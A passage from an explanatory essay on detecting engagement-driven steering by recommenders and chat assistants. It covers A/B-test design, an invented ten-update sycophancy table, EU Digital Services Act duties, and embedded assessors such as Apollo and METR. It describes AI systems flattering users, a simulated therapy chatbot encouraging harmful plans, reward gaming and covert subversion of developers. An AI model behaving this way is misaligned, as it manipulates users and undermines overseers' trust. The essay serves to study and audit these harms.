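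Spang and colleagues distinguish two quantities that an ordinary A/B test doesn't measure. The total treatment effect is the difference in outcomes between everyone having the new version and nobody having it, and here it is zero. The spillover is the new version's effect on people who don't have it. Here, their booking rate fell from 10% to 6%. If a version does much better in an A/B test than when a whole town has it, or changes the results of people who never used it, the developers should check whether its advantage comes from changing the world.

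An A/B test can also miss a change that reaches both groups, such as restaurants closing. One remedy for both problems is a switchback experiment on whole towns, like the one Google ran on its routing algorithm in ten cities. Li, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, explain that ride-hailing and delivery companies use this design because the congestion one customer causes soon clears. They also find that modeling the queue can give more precise estimates from the same experiment than the standard analysis.

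If Monday's version gets Maria into the habit of opening the app at lunchtime, the habit carries over to Tuesday. Tuesday's version then gets some of the credit, which makes the difference between the versions look smaller. The developers can check whether a version's effect continues after each switch. If it lasts longer than a few days, they should keep each town on one version for months.

That design also has drawbacks. A company may have millions of users but only a few dozen suitable towns, so a food festival in one of them can distort the result. Each town's data should also train only the version used there. Brennan and Lin simulated ways of dividing up users, data and items, and found that each reduced the bias somewhat but created new problems. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* describes complete separation as often infeasible in practice.

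### Compare the score with what happens later

A lasting rise in use doesn't show whether users are better off. To find out, the company needs a delayed measure that wasn't used in training or selection. The restaurant app could ask Maria a month later whether she would go back to the places it suggested. For a chat assistant, the company might check whether the code still runs or whether the traveller really had a ticket.

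This is most informative alongside the long-term comparison:

| | Later outcomes the same or better | Later outcomes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Extra use stops when both groups return to the same version | Probably better advice | Probably bad advice that scores well |
| Extra use continues | Trust, useful learning or a welcome new taste | Probably steering |

Experiments on search and notifications show why the delay matters. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches to finish the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that counted searches as engagement could have mistaken the extra effort for success. When Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones, time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher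 than in the comparison group.

An app that changes what people want can also make them satisfied with what they get, so satisfaction is not a complete safeguard. Measures that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as money spent or hours slept, are harder to shift this way, although somebody has to decide which of them matter. The company also has to follow up with people who stopped using the app, because average satisfaction will rise if the unhappiest users leave.

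Companies often want to avoid the wait by finding a quick measure that predicts the slow one, but chance can make a quick measure look more predictive than it is. Suppose a company runs many tests in which both groups get the same version. In some tests, one group happens to contain keener diners, who both book more and report greater satisfaction. Across all the tests, bookings will seem to predict satisfaction, even though the tests changed neither. Sigerson and colleagues recommend splitting each experiment at random into two parts, then comparing the effect on bookings in one part with the effect on satisfaction in the other, so that the same chance differences between groups don't affect both measurements.

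Even so, the company needs some long experiments to learn how quick measures relate to long-term outcomes. Fitting a formula that combines five quick measures takes at least five such experiments, and many companies have too few suitable ones. Estimating the relationship from ordinary usage records is riskier. Researchers compared several methods of doing this with the results of a 21-month experiment at Pandora and found that the methods often gave biased answers and sometimes got the direction wrong.

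### Look for small groups of users

A system can do well on average in all of these comparisons while giving a few people terrible advice. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot would do well on most of them because it encouraged harmful plans only among the 2% of users who rewarded it.

Suppose a chat assistant mistreats 2% of its users in half of their conversations. The overall rate is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1% of conversations. The chance that a random sample contains no bad conversation is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each transcript:

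| What the tester reads | Chance of seeing no bad conversation |
|---|---|
| 100 random transcripts | 37% |
| 300 random transcripts | 5% |
| 5 transcripts from affected users | 3% |

Five transcripts from the right people are therefore more useful than 300 from random users. One bad conversation in 100 also isn't enough evidence, because it looks like an ordinary mistake. Reading several conversations per person helps distinguish steering from such mistakes. If failures are concentrated in a few users, a tester who reads five conversations from each of 100 random users has an 81% chance of finding at least one person with two or more bad ones, compared with only 9% if the same 1% failure rate were spread evenly across users.

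To link the pattern to steering, the developers should check whether the affected users become more dependent and return more often. If so, the score rises because those users have changed.

The developers may not know which users to look at. They could start with people whose use rose most after an update, or give the assistant the same question with one detail of the user's background changed. If they check 40 groups and flag any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, they should expect two false alarms even when nothing is wrong, so they need to confirm each flag with a fresh sample. Reading several conversations from people who may be vulnerable is a serious intrusion, so the company should ask for their consent or have software look for the pattern first.

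### The baseline and the cost of a rerun

Each of these tests compares the system with something else, such as a frozen model, an older version or a town where habits don't pay. None of them can settle which comparison is the right one. Weng and colleagues measured Boston's income segregation in residents' real visits (0.291) and when the simulated app suggested reachable venues at random (0.163). The choice between these baselines reverses the verdict on three of their four algorithms:

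| Algorithm | Segregation | Compared with real visits | Compared with random suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.353 | 21% higher | 117% higher |
| ItemKNN | 0.283 | 3% lower | 74% higher |
| UserKNN | 0.225 | 23% lower | 38% higher |
| Markov | 0.182 | 37% lower | 12% higher |

Neither baseline is obviously what people would choose. The real visits date from 2016 and 2017, when map apps and review sites already influenced where people ate, and people don't want random suggestions. Comparing each new version with last month's treats last month's influence as acceptable and can miss slow drift, so at least one comparison should use a fixed earlier version. Methods for estimating preference shifts have the same problem because they also need a standard for which shifts are safe.

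The agency test has a more practical obstacle. Twenty rounds of selection with two-week A/B tests take 40 weeks. A company comparing two payoffs, with five runs of each to average out luck, would need ten runs, or 400 weeks if it did them one after another. It could run them side by side by splitting its users into ten groups, but each test would be less precise. The company also can't return people to the state they were in before the first run.

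Simulations avoid these delays, but Weng and colleagues' simulations needed so much computation that they left more demanding algorithms and chat assistants for later work. For a chat assistant, each round could require retraining a large language model and then simulating people's reactions to it, which are the part developers know least about.

A company could instead rescore its past tests using only newcomers and see which versions would have won. This takes almost no extra work, but it shows only the first point at which the company would have chosen a different version, because that choice would have changed the candidates in the next round. The company also needs to have kept the results for the versions it rejected.

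## Auditing the whole update process

An outside auditor who receives only the latest version of Maria's restaurant app may find that nine of its top twenty suggestions are chains. The auditor can't tell from that version whether the company wanted more chains, whether retraining added them, or whether they stayed because people who eat at chains open the app more often. To find out, the auditor has to examine the company's metrics, training signals, experiments and launch decisions over many updates.

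Apollo Research, which tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, objects to single-version tests for a related reason. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo is concerned with AI systems that escape their developers' control, but the argument is even stronger for a restaurant ranking, because testing a fixed formula can't reveal the selection that produced it.

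### Six kinds of record

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Metric definitions, with the date and reason for each change | What counted as success, and did the company redefine it along the way? |
| Reward weights and sources of training data | Which user reactions did training reward, and how strongly? |
| All experiments, including rejected variants | Did the winners differ from the losers in a way nobody asked for? |
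| Launch memos | Which result decided the release? |
| Overruled objections | What did staff know, and who decided to go ahead? |
| Archived versions, with their system prompts | How has behaviour changed, measured by the same test? |

A company has little use for the variants it rejects, but the version it ships is hard to interpret without them. If the shipped version flatters users, the rejected ones may have flattered them even more, in which case the launch decision reduced the flattery.

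Records of objections should include the company's answers. The nonprofit METR (2025), which evaluates advanced AI models, made 17 recommendations when it reviewed OpenAI's risk testing for the gpt-oss models. OpenAI reported adopting nine and told METR why it rejected the others. If OpenAI kept a similar record of its own testers' objections, an auditor could check whether the testers had warned managers about HH's sycophancy or only about its tone.

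Public documents rarely fill these gaps. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on openness, gives OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. OpenAI says the data for two of its models included information its users "provide or generate", but outsiders can't tell from this whether the models were rewarded in training for getting a thumbs-up.

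### Ten updates of a chat assistant

Suppose a company updates its chat assistant ten times in a year. Each time, it trains five candidates, tests them on users and ships one. The auditor gets all 50 candidates and the version that preceded them, puts the same 10,000 questions to each, and counts how often the answer praises a plan with an obvious flaw. The starting version does so 10% of the time. The other numbers, also invented, might look like this:

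| Update | Rise in return visits | Flattering answers, average candidate | Flattering answers, shipped version | Change from training (points) | Change from selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 10.2% | 11.0% | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 11.1% | 12.1% | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 11.9% | 11.6% | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 13.2% | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 13.3% | 14.0% | +0.1 | +0.7 |
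| 6 | 0.9% | 17.0% | 18.4% | +3.0 | +1.4 |
| 7 | 0.6% | 18.2% | 19.5% | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| 8 | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.1% | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| 9 | 0.5% | 19.3% | 20.6% | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% | +0.1 | +1.3 |

The last two columns split each change in flattery into two parts:

new release − old release = (average candidate − old release) + (new release − average candidate)

The first part shows how far training moved the candidates as a group, and the second shows what the company added by choosing one of them. Evolutionary biologists similarly use the Price equation to separate selection from other changes between generations.

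An auditor might begin by plotting flattery against the launch metric, return visits. Flattery rises from 10% at the start to 22% by the time return visits have risen by almost 5%. This doesn't establish that the metric drove the increase, because anything else that grew over the year, such as the assistant's skill at maths, would show the same pattern.

The split between selection and training is better evidence. Selection accounts for 8.6 of the 12 points and training for 3.4, of which 3.0 came from update 6. The auditor would therefore check the reward records for that update, and might find that the company had just added a reward for thumbs-up ratings. In eight of the ten updates, the winner flattered users more than the average candidate did. If flattery were unrelated to which candidate won, and winners were equally likely to fall above or below the average, at least eight of the ten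 would fall above it about 5% of the time. The two exceptions, updates 3 and 8, also had the smallest rises in return visits.

As with guardrail metrics, each step is small enough to pass on its own, so a company that blocked any rise of more than 5 points would have approved all ten updates. A smaller test would also hide most of the steps. Chance typically moves each score by 0.3 or 0.4 points with 10,000 questions, but would move it by more than a point with 500.

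The winning candidates might have had some other merit, such as accuracy, that happened to come with flattery. To check, the auditor can reapply the launch rule to each update's saved results, leaving out return visits. If less flattering candidates would have won, the winners were probably chosen because of return visits. To establish steering, the auditor would also need the company's comparisons of newcomers with long-term users.

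### What outsiders can see

Few auditors can get all six records. Most have to work with some of the following:

| Access | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | What the system shows to a profile the auditor controls, before and after an update | How real people change, or why the company shipped the update |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw and did | People who don't volunteer, and versions the company rejected |
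| Platform data for researchers | Patterns across many users, including small groups | Anything the company didn't log or the request didn't cover |
| Work inside the company | Rewards, experiments, rejected versions and decisions | Anything outside the agreed scope, and some evidence can't be published |

Test accounts cost little and don't expose anyone's private life. For a chat assistant, an auditor who started before the first update could use them to fill in the "shipped version" column above, but not the column for the average candidate. The auditor would therefore see flattery rise without learning whether training or selection had raised it. Bots also have no habits to change, so they can help detect drift but not steering.

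Donated data come from real people, like the 806 volunteers whose Twitter feeds researchers collected in 2023. If an assistant mistreats 2% of its users, a representative sample of that size would contain about 16 of them. Volunteers may not be representative, since someone who depends on a chatbot may be reluctant to share the conversations. Interviews can help find harms that aren't in the logs. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes two Amnesty International studies of how TikTok's feed can draw children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Amnesty also spoke with young people and bereaved parents, though their accounts don't show how common the problem is.

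Platform data can show that if researchers get enough of it, but records of clicks and return visits don't include the reward weights or the launch memos. Someone has to read those inside the company or make the company hand them over. In 2025, METR reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on this evidence, which readers can't check for themselves.

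### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this access compulsory. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What the company must do | Limits for an audit of updates |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main criteria its recommender uses and any options for changing them | Doesn't require exact weights or their history |
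| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | Many small updates can pass between assessments |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The company picks the measures, and regulators judge them later |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditor access to relevant data | The audit checks compliance with the Act, and the company hires the auditor |
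| 40 | Give regulators data and explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them; give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks | Researchers must link their request to such a risk, and companies can object that it would expose trade secrets |

Article 27 applies to online platforms in general, apart from small ones, while the other four apply only to the very large services. Regulators' power under Article 40 to demand an explanation of testing comes closest to the audit sketched above. A regulator could ask how a platform uses A/B tests to choose between rankings.

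By 2026, the European Commission had begun enforcing these duties against feed design but had not reached a final decision. In February, it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can contest. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to the way an endless stream of new videos could put people in "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance's 2025 turnover reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for.

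A second accusation, on 6 November, concerned the recommender itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services Act* describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the case is based on Articles 34 and 35 and has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

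The Commission can win its case against TikTok without proving steering, because it only has to show that the company failed to assess the risk properly or act on it. The DSA is therefore easier to enforce than a test for steering, and it is broader because it also covers harmful side effects. But a ruling against TikTok wouldn't establish whether its algorithm had learned to change its users.

The process is slow. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), published by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts this as the fifth preliminary finding in the TikTok proceedings and notes that none has had far-reaching consequences for the company. But the Commission did fine X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

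### Whether the law covers chat assistants

The Digital Services Act now covers part of ChatGPT. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that the chat assistant counts as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to users' mental well-being.

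The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people use ChatGPT through ordinary conversation, which doesn't always search the web. Maria's question about her noodle bar might therefore fall outside the designated service. They see a case for including the chat function anyway, because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", but the Commission hasn't decided. Article 27 may not apply either, since it is written for platforms rather than search engines.

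In any case, approved researchers can request OpenAI's data under Article 40 once the duties apply. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already requesting Google's data this way to find out whether the company's AI-written summaries take clicks away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for sycophancy scores and return visits after each update, if they could tie them to a risk such as harm to mental health.

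### Assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, two AI companies voluntarily let outsiders work inside them. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-person team from METR. The team members have company laptops and can use roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

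OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026 with four assessors, each with a narrower task:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | The models' internal workings, to help OpenAI monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitoring works |
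| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward gaming |

None of these tasks is an audit of engagement metrics, A/B tests or the choice between candidate versions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", whereas the April 2025 flattery problem got through a test on the public. Anthropic's arrangement is broader, but its stated subject is also the risk from advanced models, and its announcement doesn't list product experiments among the things METR will review. METR might still come across them, since Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

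Existing kinds of assessors could carry out the broader audit. Apollo will use training data, records of changes to training and conversations with researchers to check OpenAI's claim that training did not reward subversion. An audit of sycophancy could use much the same evidence to check whether training rewarded flattery, but it would also need the A/B results and launch memos.

Some of the current terms would hinder such an audit. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An assessor working under these terms in April 2025 could have missed the staff discussion of HH's sycophancy. Apollo also must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff who aren't on an approved list.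 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Publication rules can also limit what the public learns from an audit. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That rule would presumably cover rejected candidates, so Transluce could publish the "shipped version" column of the ten-update table but not the comparison with them that reveals selection. OpenAI's board-level safety committee would still receive the full report.

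### Privacy, secrets, cost and paperwork

People tell chat assistants about their health and families, which is a good reason to keep outsiders from reading the logs. Most of the audit can be done without the logs. The ten-update example uses test questions, saved models and total return visits. An auditor needs real conversations mainly to look for small groups of badly treated users, and could run that search on the company's own machines and take away only the counts.

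Reward weights are harder to publish, because rivals could copy them and spammers could write posts to suit them. Anthropic gives similar reasons for relying on evaluators instead of publishing everything. An auditor who has seen the weights can report that selection increased flattery without revealing them, but the public then has to trust the auditor, so it matters who controls the report. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

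Developers can also control an audit by delaying publication of its findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole, which attackers could use, but harder to justify for a flattering assistant, whose users would benefit from an immediate warning.

The computing cost is modest. Putting 10,000 questions to 51 versions takes 510,000 answers, about half as many as a single version of Meta's chatbot gave in the heart-emoji trial. Skilled people cost more. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which could pay for close audits of a few leading developers but not of every shopping or restaurant app. Smaller companies could keep the records and open them only when complaints or outside tests gave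 a reason to look.

The best-supported objection to these audits is that they may produce only paperwork. Martin reports that TikTok had named some of the dangers in its own risk assessments, but the Commission's investigators concluded that it hadn't analysed them properly or set adequate safeguards. Audits with inside access can fail in the same way. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on real decisions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has social ties to AI companies' staff, too few people, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

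Gyges is right about authority, since a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. The findings still have value, because a published report can embarrass a company or prompt a regulator to investigate. The embedded assessors are close to the work but can't compel anything, and EU regulators, who have legal force, have limited day-to-day knowledge of product decisions. A law that gave auditors a right to the experiment records would combine legal force with close knowledge of the work.

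An audit is also less likely to become a formality if the auditor tests archived models instead of only reading documents. Documents are easier to sanitize, because staff may stop writing down objections that they know outsiders will read, and a launch memo can leave out the real reason for a decision. Once a sycophancy score can block a launch, the company also has a reason to train for the auditor's questions. It can't prepare for them if the auditor writes new ones every year, and putting the new questions to all the archived models keeps the scores comparable.
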